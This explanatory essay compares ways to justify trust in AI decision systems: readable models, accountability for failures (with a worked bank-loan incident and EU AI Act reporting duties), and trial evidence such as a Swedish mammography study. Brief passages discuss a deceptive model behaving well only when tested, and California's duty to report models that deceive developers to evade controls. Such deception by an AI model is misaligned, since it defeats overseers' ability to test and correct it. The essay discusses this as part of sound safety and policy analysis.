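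In that model the starting value is about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. For a patient with both who is otherwise average, the total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which converts to a 30% risk of death. Suppose the patient also has asthma, and the asthma term subtracts 0.5 (an invented figure). The total falls to −1.35 and the risk to 21%. A hospital that admits everyone above 25% would send this patient home. A doctor can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or making it positive, without changing the other curves.

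Additive models can still be hard to read. A second model by Caruana and colleagues, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. Nobody can keep them all in mind, although a doctor can look at the few that matter most for one patient. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular methods also produce pairwise maps so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's much simpler shapes were nearly as accurate on six benchmarks.

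### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, which here means tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as income or age.

In two medical prediction tasks, a readable model was about as accurate as boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees and is hard to read. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairwise terms reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees. On readmission, with almost 200,000 patients in the training data, the scores were 0.783 and 0.784. Plain logistic regression, which is also readable, did worse on both tasks, at 0.843 and 0.752, so the type of readable model matters.

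Rudin compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and number of past offences. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. This shows that courts gain little from keeping COMPAS secret, but it is weaker evidence about complex models, because COMPAS is a formula that experts designed around a questionnaire, and Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it.

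In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes on FICO's data.

Rudin also argues that this should happen often, because limited data usually allow many different models to predict about equally well. If those models are numerous and varied, at least one is probably simple. The argument is plausible for outcomes such as loan defaults, which depend partly on events after the lending decision that no model has data on, like a divorce or a lost job. It doesn't guarantee that a simple model will predict as well on a particular dataset.

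Broader and more recent comparisons are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public benchmark of 51 real datasets on which developers compare methods for tabular data. On a leaderboard in its first paper, tuned neural networks and boosted trees were close together at the top. Since then a new type has overtaken both: *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks that learn from huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the results for 99 methods, including the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model:

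| Method | Readable? | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error is, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |
| EBM | Yes, one curve at a time | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. The ratings imply that CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 70% of datasets, and that Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98%. The last column shows how large the difference is. If the error is the distance from a perfect AUC, reducing it by a fifth would raise an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on a competing foundation model, also ranks such models at the top of the benchmark.

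Additive models came closer to the leaders in other tests. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, ran a new additive model on 300 datasets. It came 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. They then removed a region of the data from training and tested the model only on that region, which is closer to what happens when a bank starts lending to a new kind of customer. On 18 of 22 datasets, its accuracy fell less than that of a leading boosted-tree method. However, the model uses every possible pair of inputs. With the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data, that would mean 1,035 heat maps, which is probably more than anyone would read.

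Choosing a readable model takes work too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will default, the rankings varied so much between datasets that a developer has to try several methods. Methods that search for the simplest possible model also took much longer to train.

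Rudin's claim holds up against boosted trees on several of the tasks that matter most, but it has become harder to defend as a general statement about tabular data. The proposed ban applies only if an interpretable model performs equally well, so a vendor could now avoid it by showing that a foundation model is one percentage point better. The weaker proposal handles this better because the buyer sees both figures and can decide whether the extra point is worth a model that nobody can check. The buyer should also remember that TabArena scores models on held-back cases from the same data, and the asthma rule improves a model's score on that kind of test.

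### Images, text and code

No readable model comes close to large neural networks at recognising images, answering questions or writing code. Additive models need inputs that are meaningful individually, which rules out single pixels. Words have individual meanings, but their effect depends on the words around them. For example, "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Similarly, a few lines of code can depend on a definition hundreds of lines earlier. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Additive models remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. Deep neural networks generally perform better where data are plentiful.

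For images, Rudin proposes building some interpretability into the network. One design from her group identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks the researchers built it from. A person can see which comparisons decided the result, which isn't possible with most image models, but an ordinary neural network still computes how similar two throats are. Nobody has used this approach to build a system that can write a working program.

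### Learning to read large models

Developers of large language models therefore cannot simply switch to an interpretable alternative. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that they must learn to interpret the models they have. His April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes such systems as "grown" more than built. Developers set the conditions for training, but nobody designs the resulting mechanisms, which consist of billions of numbers.

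Amodei argues that developers who don't understand a model's mechanisms cannot predict which harmful behaviours it might show, and can find ways around its safeguards only by trying them one at a time. Deception is even harder to test for, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever someone tests it. The pneumonia data misled researchers by accident, but a deceptive model might itself produce the misleading evidence. Amodei compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is not a method you would depend on.

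Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", an examination of a model's internal workings that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei is more cautious, betting strongly that the method will be reliable within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but also expects that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then, as soon as 2026 or 2027. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work" and urges companies to spend more on interpretability research. To gain time for this research, among other reasons, Amodei also favours export controls on chips to China.

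This goal is more modest than Rudin's. A scan that detects most problems would not let anyone follow the whole calculation, as the points table does, or provide a reason to a refused applicant. Amodei also opposes making such scans compulsory for now, because the methods are so immature that it is unclear what a law should require. He proposes that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since it sells large models and hopes that explaining them will attract customers. Even so, no developer could yet comply with a law that required it to understand a large language model, whereas a lender could comply today with a law that required it to use a points table.

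## The view that trust rests on explaining how failures are found, stopped and prevented

Few airline passengers could explain how a jet engine works, and few patients know how their tablets work, but they have good reason to rely on both because other people are accountable when something goes wrong. Mechanics inspect aircraft on a fixed schedule, pilots report faults, regulators can ground every aircraft of one type, and independent investigators publish what they learn about crashes. Doctors report suspected side effects, and manufacturers can use the batch number on a packet to recall faulty tablets.

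Some engineers and policy researchers think trust in AI should work the same way. The loan applicant would not need to follow the model's calculation if the bank could show how it notices harm, stops it and keeps it from happening again. A company can give at least most of this explanation for any model, even a large language model.

### Kroll's case against the "black box"

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People built it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use. They had reasons, or should have had, and others can examine those reasons even if nobody can trace the calculation. Kroll criticises organisations that apply machine learning to their data without working out what the results should capture, and then say that they cannot understand the system. He calls this use of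 inadequate technology "malpractice".

According to Kroll, people can understand a system through its design by asking who set its requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know that the system meets the requirements in practice. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and outcomes. A reviewer might ask the bank who made savings a criterion and why, and then check how many of the approved borrowers repaid. Even with good design documents, these measurements are still needed because the world changes. A savings threshold of 10 may suit one year's applicants but shut out reliable borrowers five years later.

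This view draws on safety engineering. Engineers who design aircraft, medical devices or power plants start with properties that must always hold. For example, if a cockpit control must always move the matching surface of the aircraft, they may fit several actuators (the devices that move the surface) in case one fails. For safety-critical software, developers also write an *assurance case*, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. The bank could also set a property that must always hold, such as that the savings figure the model uses equals the one the applicant gave.

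Kroll sees much less value in explaining individual outputs. Such explanations describe the mechanism without showing that using it was sensible, and the explanation for a wrong output can be as plausible as the explanation for a right one. In Kroll's example, a lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and are therefore more creditworthy. An accurate explanation of a refusal would then mention the applicant's clothes. But nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and the lender should have rejected the model before any applicant needed an explanation.

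This is a good answer to companies that say their systems are too complex to explain. It is a less convincing reason to omit individual explanations, which Kroll says do not remedy opacity. The applicant whose savings of 12 reached the model as 0 still needs an explanation. The argument also fits large language models less well than credit models. Developers of large language models can write down what a model should do, but they cannot tell from its design whether it will do it, so they have to rely mostly on measurement.

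### Explanation without repair

In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman argues that explanations may be necessary for trust but are unlikely to be sufficient, because understanding how a biased model reached its result does not make the result less biased. Students in England protested when they learned that a simple algorithm had used their schools' past results to set their grades, a method that favoured pupils at rich schools. Knowing about the algorithm gave the students good reason to distrust it, but the knowledge alone did not change anyone's grade.

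Newman also objects that explanations leave the people affected by a model to decide whether its process is good enough, and to force the company to change it when it isn't. Those tasks require testing, evaluation, independent audits and liability rules, which together should lead someone to fix the problems that explanations reveal.

### Five questions for the bank

An application-level account has to answer five questions:

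1. Which effects count as undesirable?
2. How does the operator notice them?
3. Who can stop the system, and how?
4. What caused the failure?
5. What did the operator change, and how did it test the change?

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 loan applications a week and the model normally approves 62% of them. One Monday the vendor installs an update. By the end of the week, the approval rate has fallen to 41%.

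The bank wrote its list of undesirable effects before first using the model. The list includes refusing people who meet both thresholds, approving people who don't, and treating groups of applicants differently for reasons unrelated to repayment. Without such a list, the bank's managers could see a fall in approvals as good news, since a stricter lender usually has fewer bad loans.

To notice a problem, the bank has to tell it apart from chance. If each application has a 62% chance of approval, the weekly rate typically varies by

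$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{1000}}\approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. The bank has set an alarm at three times that distance, so it goes off below about 57%. A rate of 41% is far outside the normal range, but the bank calculates the rate only once a week and does not see the fall until the following Monday. A daily check on 200 applications would have needed a wider margin, with the alarm at about 52%, and would almost certainly have caught the problem on the first evening.

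The head of credit risk has the authority to switch the model off without asking the vendor, and does so that morning. Loan officers take over the decisions, and the bank holds back the refusal letters it hasn't sent.

Next, the staff look for the cause by comparing applications from different sources. The approval rate in the branches is still 62%, but nobody who applied through the bank's mobile app has been approved since the update. In the logs, the staff find that the app writes savings of 12,400 euros as "12.400", with a point to mark the thousands, as is common in much of Europe. The updated software reads this as 12 euros and 40 cents. The app accounts for 34% of applications, and 34% of 62% is 21 percentage points, so this mistake explains the whole fall. When the vendor installs the update on a test copy, the approval rate drops in the same way. The vendor also finds that its own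 tests missed the problem because all its test files came from branches.

The vendor corrects the software, adds files from the app to its tests, and adds a check that sends an application to a loan officer if the model's savings figure differs from the applicant's. It then runs 5,000 past applications through the corrected version, half of them from the app, and gets the same decisions as before the update. The bank reruns the week's 340 app applications through the model, finds that it should have approved 211 of them, and writes to those applicants. It now checks the approval rate every day, separately for the app and the branches.

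Nobody had to explain why the thresholds are 50 and 10, and the bank could have given nearly the same account if the model had been a neural network. But the method works best for large failures. If the update had misread only 2% of applications, about 12 people would have been wrongly refused and the approval rate would have fallen by 1.2 points, less than it typically varies by chance. Those people would have had to find the mistake themselves from the savings figure in their letters.

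### How the AI Act covers the questions

The AI Act spreads the five answers over several articles. Most of them will not bind the vendor or the bank before December 2027.

| Question | Articles | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects are undesirable? | 73, with the definition of a serious incident | The developer reports deaths, serious harm and the other outcomes in the definition |
| How does anyone notice? | 12, 26 and 72 | The system logs events automatically; the deployer monitors it in use; the developer collects and analyses data on its performance throughout its lifetime |
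| Who can stop it? | 14 and 26 | The developer makes it possible to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button; the deployer gives the task of oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and suspends use if it has reason to suspect a risk |
| What was the cause? | 20 and 73 | The developer investigates |
| What changed? | 20 and 73 | The developer corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system |

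These duties are less specific than the bank's account. Article 12 lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. A lender's log might therefore record that the savings figure arrived as "12.400" but not that the software read it as 12.4. Under Article 26, banks meet the duty to monitor a system if they follow the internal governance rules in financial law.

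The Commission was originally going to set a compulsory template for the developer's monitoring under Article 72. The AI Omnibus, published on EUR-Lex, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that developers could fit the monitoring to their own organisation. Neither Article 20 nor Article 73 states how a developer must test a correction before the system goes back into use.

### Reporting and investigating serious incidents

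Article 73 comes closest to the way regulators treat aircraft accidents. Its reporting deadlines depend on the harm (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). A developer must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

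A developer may submit an incomplete first report, so it can't put off reporting until it knows the cause. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The national authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. These can include recalls and sales bans, according to *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A developer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

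Article 73 also protects evidence by barring the developer, until it has told the authorities, from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates to the components involved, overwritten training data and modified log files among the changes to consider. In a case that falls under Article 73, the vendor therefore may not patch the software at once, although that is the most natural reaction. The bank could still switch the model off straight away, but the vendor should keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs, and notify the authority before changing anything.

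The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025, but it is still not final. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which already takes account of the AI Omnibus.

If the final version resembles the draft, the vendor might not have to report the bank's failure. The misread savings are clearly a malfunction, since the draft's examples of malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. The draft also gives a loan refused because of a wrong credit score as an example of indirect harm. But an infringement of fundamental rights must be reported only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. The draft's lending example is a system that excludes people because of the origin of their names or their neighbourhood. A misread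 decimal point is not discrimination of this kind, except perhaps if most of the app's users belong to one age group.

The draft also excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by the system's users. If the bank had changed the number format in its app without telling the vendor, the vendor could argue that it had nothing to report, even though the same 211 people would have been refused. Article 20 would still require the vendor to correct a system that no longer met the Act's requirements. None of these articles requires the vendor or the bank to tell the 211 applicants what happened. The Act's reports go to authorities, so the applicants, whose trust is at stake, depend on what the bank chooses to tell them.

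### The most capable general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55, which covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm alliance act legal, the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Aviation authorities treat many safety reports in a similar way, because people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet.

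The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for incident reports, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of the model. Signatories also agree to analyse the root cause of an incident. They must describe the outputs that led to it and the factors that contributed to those outputs, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer can do much of this from its logs, without knowing how the model computed the outputs.

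The code also requires companies to assign responsibility for risk in advance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people assigned each one are entitled to staff, money, information and computing power. Someone responsible for stopping a model, for example, could not do the job without access to its logs. According to the report, these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries.

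Under the Act's definition, an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the listed harms, so a near miss does not count. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Aviation rules are stricter, since airlines must also report many events in which nobody was hurt.

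California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers one kind of near miss. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

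The California report needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It need not give the cause or describe a correction. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they identify and respond to such incidents. The public can therefore learn how a large company plans to respond to a failure, but the state may not learn from an individual report whether the company followed its plan.

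### When nobody knows the cause

The bank answered the fourth question completely, but not every operator can. Critics object that an operator who does not know the cause of a failure cannot show that it will not happen again. If the bank had never noticed the decimal point and had just restored the previous version of the software, approvals would have returned to 62%, and the bank would have known that the update was to blame. But it would not have known whether the next update contained the same mistake, and it could have kept testing with files from the branches, which would all have passed.

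Retesting does provide some evidence without a known cause. If a failure affects a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 5,000 tests without a failure, the vendor can be 95% confident that the failure affects fewer than 0.06% of applications. At 52,000 applications a year, there could still be up to about 31 wrong decisions a year. This estimate holds only if the test cases resemble future applications, and the operator may need to know the cause of the failure to judge whether they do. For example, testing on branch files would not have revealed a fault that occurs only in the app, however many files were used.

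An opaque model makes the cause even harder to find. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, points out that the people who set a decision system's goals, develop its criteria and apply them to individual cases rely on explanations from one another, and that an inscrutable tool can disrupt this exchange. In the bank's case, the loan officers knew what normal applicants look like and the vendor knew what it had updated. If the vendor had also replaced a neural network at the same time, it would have had trouble ruling out that the new network had learned to treat savings differently. The fourth answer in an application-level account can therefore depend on a developer-level explanation.

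Defenders of the view can reply that operators need to prevent the harm, which they can sometimes do without preventing or understanding the fault. In January 2013, for example, regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after lithium-ion batteries overheated on two aircraft. Investigators concluded that a battery cell had short-circuited internally but could not establish for certain why. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft, and the planes returned to service that spring. A year after the grounding, a cell overheated on a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, but the damage stayed inside the box.

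The steel box works whatever causes the short circuit. The bank's new check likewise sends an application to a loan officer whenever the two savings figures differ, whether the reason is a decimal point, a faulty database or something nobody has thought of. It doesn't help if the model starts to misjudge correctly read applications, because a wrong refusal looks just like a right one. Containment is much harder for a chatbot that sometimes gives convincing but wrong medical advice than for overheating batteries, which are easy to recognise, because the operator would need a reliable way to tell which answers are wrong.

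Evidence about repeat failures could show how often the reply holds. Authorities could track the incidents that developers report under Articles 55 and 73. They could then compare cases where the developer confirmed a cause by reproducing the failure with cases where it only contained the failure and retested. If the systems in the second group caused harm again more often over the same amount of use, that would support the objection. The comparison would have to take into account that failures with unknown causes may be harder to fix anyway.

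Researchers could avoid that problem with an experiment in which they plant the same faults in copies of several systems and assign the copies to teams at random. Some teams would have to find the cause before restarting the system, while the others could only contain the fault and retest the system. The researchers would then run all the repaired systems on new kinds of input and count the harmful outputs. In both studies, each team or company should record whether it believes it knows the cause before restarting the system, because people may later be too confident that they understood a failure that never returned.

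## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

Some philosophers and medical researchers would base trust in AI mainly on evidence that it works. They hold that a record of good results in fair tests justifies relying on a system, whether or not anyone can explain it. A fair test uses new cases that resemble the ones the system will handle in use, and compares the system with whatever it would replace. Boeing's engineers used a steel box to contain a battery fault that nobody could fully explain, and the best evidence for the box was likewise that it worked when another cell overheated.

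On this view, requiring explanations can do harm if it leads people to choose a system that performs worse. Suppose a readable model detects 85% of the cases of a disease and an opaque one detects 90%, with equally few false alarms. Among 10,000 people with the disease, choosing the readable model leaves 500 more undiagnosed.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and are still not certain why it helps. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand most of the causes involved. Doctors understand far fewer of the causes of disease, so London thinks it is a mistake to hold medical software to the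 standard of explanation expected of engineers.

Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes much more tissue than other breast cancer operations, because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This reasoning was easy to understand, but a series of clinical trials showed that it was wrong.

London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless those models benefit patients enough to make up for their errors. London proposes instead that developers test a system for one specific task on data from several places, then run trials that compare it with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients. Doctors would use the system only for that task, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases.

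London draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk: nobody should use such a model to decide who can safely stay at home until it has passed tests on that question. This is right, but a trial would have had to send some asthmatic patients home to reveal the danger, while reading the rule revealed it without putting anyone at risk. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial starts.

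Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object that an accurate system does not necessarily benefit patients. Doctors may ignore advice they do not understand, so a less accurate system that they understand could save more lives. This is a good argument against judging systems by their accuracy in a laboratory. It is weaker against London, because a trial that measured patients' health would show no benefit if doctors ignored the system.

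Hatherley and colleagues also mention a study with citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and then give their views. The jurors were less likely to value explanation over accuracy in health care than in other settings. This supports London's argument about medicine, but it is also a reason not to apply that argument unchanged to decisions about loans or jobs.

### Believing a result without following the calculation

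In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend reliance on opaque systems by appealing to reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. For example, people can trust what they see in good light without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma apply this theory to software and call the result *computational reliabilism*.

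In their example, a hospital uses an opaque program to calculate chemotherapy doses. The staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can show that it is without anyone having to follow the calculation. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data. They can check that the results do not depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. They can also point to the successes and failures of earlier systems, and to the judgment of medical experts.

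Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations would be a better justification, because the hospital would also need a reason to believe the program that produces them. If the reason is that the explaining program did well in tests, the hospital could have just relied on tests of the dosing program. The argument does not apply to a points table, which people can read directly.

The paper is less clear about whether reliability is enough, because it elsewhere calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient", as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. A later statement of the theory, *Beyond transparency* (2025), bases the justification on evidence external to the algorithm and does not require anyone to reveal the algorithm's inner workings.

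A doctor who is justified in believing a program's prediction must still decide what to do about it. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma think the data can support either choice, so doctors must weigh the options and discuss them with patients or their families.

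### The "false hope" of explaining single cases

In a 2021 paper, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam called current approaches to explainable AI in health care a "false hope". Cinà and colleagues, who disagree with much of the paper, summarise its main distinction. Explanation methods can help people understand how a system behaves in general, but they do not help a doctor decide whether to believe its output about one patient. The doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and has to fall back on intuition.

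Heat maps colour the parts of a scan that most influenced a model's output, but they do not show what the model detected there. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor may assume that the model recognised the kidney, and a wrong diagnosis can then look well founded. In Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, a researcher who tested such maps calls them "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend rigorous validation instead, including on data from outside the institution that developed the model.

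Cinà and colleagues reply that the criticism applies mostly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, whereas an entry in a patient's record does mean something. If an explanation highlights body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can judge whether they are sensible grounds for the prediction. The same is true of an applicant's savings.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening provides the best example of evidence without explanation. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) describes a trial in which Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software sorted the mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists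 find suspicious areas. The researchers then counted *interval cancers*, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of cancer-free women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

If the two methods were equally good at detecting cancer, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they did. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results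 in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, interim results also showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial showed that radiologists in this programme detected more cancers with the software than without it and raised no more false alarms. Nobody had to explain the software's scores to show this. But the trial had no group in which radiologists received a fuller explanation or used a more readable model, so it does not show that explanations are useless. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves…* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and did not evaluate long-term outcomes.

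Long-term outcomes matter because the gain in detection was much larger than the fall in interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening detected about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some may have been dangerous tumours that the radiologists caught early. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

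The trial gives an individual patient only odds. Its figures imply that about three in ten of the women recalled for further tests in the AI group had cancer. Among those whom screening cleared, about 1.6 in 1,000 later had an interval cancer, but the trial cannot show whether a particular woman is one of them. For a woman who is recalled, more scans or a biopsy will usually soon show whether she has cancer, and can correct a false alarm even if nobody knows why the software gave her a high score.

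Outside medicine, EU law requires much weaker evidence. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but they will not have to run a trial comparing the system with the method it replaces.

### When patients or machines change

A good test result may not hold for new patients or equipment. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past screenings in the UK, where it detected more cancers than the first human reader. They then ran it at 12 sites in London without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the software's threshold for recalling a woman using images from 2016. On images from 2023, the software would have recalled 11.3% of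 women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it still ranked mammograms well by risk, but the old threshold no longer suited the new images.

Changing the threshold does not always solve the problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a different program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With one threshold for all three, it flagged about 90% of the cancers on two types but only 23 of 35 on the third. Giving the third type its own threshold raised this to 27, whereas radiologists had detected 33. These numbers are small, but the program's overall detection rate of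 84% would not have shown the difference.

Véliz and colleagues use this kind of change to criticise the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, but developers update their models, and the world that produced the training data changes. In their example, a model learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may overestimate the severity of cancer in that area, and some patients may have surgery they do not need.

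Defenders of testing can reply that the British and Swiss researchers found these problems by measuring results, without explaining any of the software's outputs. They can also call for new tests for each type of machine and each major update, along with monitoring after release. But trials take time. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and its main result appeared in January 2026, and a developer can release many versions in almost five years. People who know what the model responds to can more easily decide which updates need a new trial.

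### What an average says about one refusal

A system can perform better overall and still make some people worse off. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's software. The human and the software together found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. These figures give a screening programme good reason to prefer the software, even though those 40 women would have been better off without it.

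A model's average accuracy can even count against someone who complains. Suppose the bank's model makes the right decision in 98% of cases, but the wrong one for the applicant whose savings were entered as 0 instead of 12. A bank employee who knows only the average will assume that the applicant's complaint is probably wrong.

It is also unclear which average to use. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that whether a doctor or a system is more reliable can depend on the level at which they are compared. For example, the system may do better across all patients but worse than the doctor on a rare form of the disease. If they disagree about a patient who might have the rare form, their overall records do not show which of them to believe.

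Defenders can use the "false hope" argument to reply that an explanation does not prove a single decision right either. This reply is strong for a heat map of a scan but much weaker for a loan, where an explanation that includes the savings figure shows the applicant exactly what went wrong. Defenders could also say that the best way to check one decision is to review the case, as a biopsy does after a mammogram. But a biopsy is a normal part of follow-up, and a bank may never review a refusal unless the applicant objects, which is hard to do without reasons.

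### Uses with no agreed result to test

Doctors can confirm whether a woman has breast cancer, but employers do not agree on what makes someone a good hire. An employer could use sales, years in the job or managers' ratings, and each measure might favour different candidates. If managers rate some groups unfairly, software that predicts their ratings perfectly will be just as unfair. The employer also never learns how the rejected candidates would have done. Lenders have a clearer measure in repayment, but they see it only for the loans they approve.

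Medicine has a milder form of the problem. Véliz and colleagues note that diagnostic software may contain assumptions about what counts as a normal body. A chemotherapy recommendation may depend on how much pain the patient is supposed to accept for a longer life.

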